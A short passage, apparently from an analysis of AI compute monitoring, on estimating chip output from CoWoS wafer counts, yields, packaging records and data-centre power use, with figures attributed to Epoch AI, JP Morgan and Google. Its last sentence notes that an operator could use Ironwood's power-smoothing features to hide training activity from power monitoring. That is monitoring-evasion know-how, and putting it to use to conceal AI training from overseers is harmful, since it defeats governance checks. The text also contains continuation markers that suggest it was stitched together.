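Wafer orders also don't always show who will use the chips. Broadcom handles TPU manufacturing but also works for other companies, and Amazon uses partners such as Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs needed 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while JP Morgan attributes 96,000 to Broadcom. Epoch AI suggests that chips for Broadcom's other customers, such as Meta, could explain part of the gap.

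Comparing wafers with finished chips would be a second check, but it would require the fab's yield data. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA disclosed that it had shipped 3 million Blackwells by October 2025. With dies at the reticle limit, making them would take 130,000 wafers at a yield of 85% and 221,000 at 50%. Unsold stocks, such as NVIDIA's H200s, also complicate the comparison.

Packaging records could help, though TSMC's would be incomplete. Chiam and colleagues note that Amkor, a US company, has packaged H200s for NVIDIA, and that Google and Amazon are adopting a rival packaging technique from Intel.

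A rise in power use per wafer would point to higher clock speeds or a move to denser chips such as the MI355X, neither of which would show up in wafer counts.

Monitoring power use might reveal when operators switch chips from inference to training, which counting wafers would not. Google (2025) describes power swings of several megawatts within seconds or less during large-scale pre-training, as thousands of chips start and stop together. But Ironwood has hardware and software features that smooth out these swings, so an operator could hide the pattern while protecting the grid.
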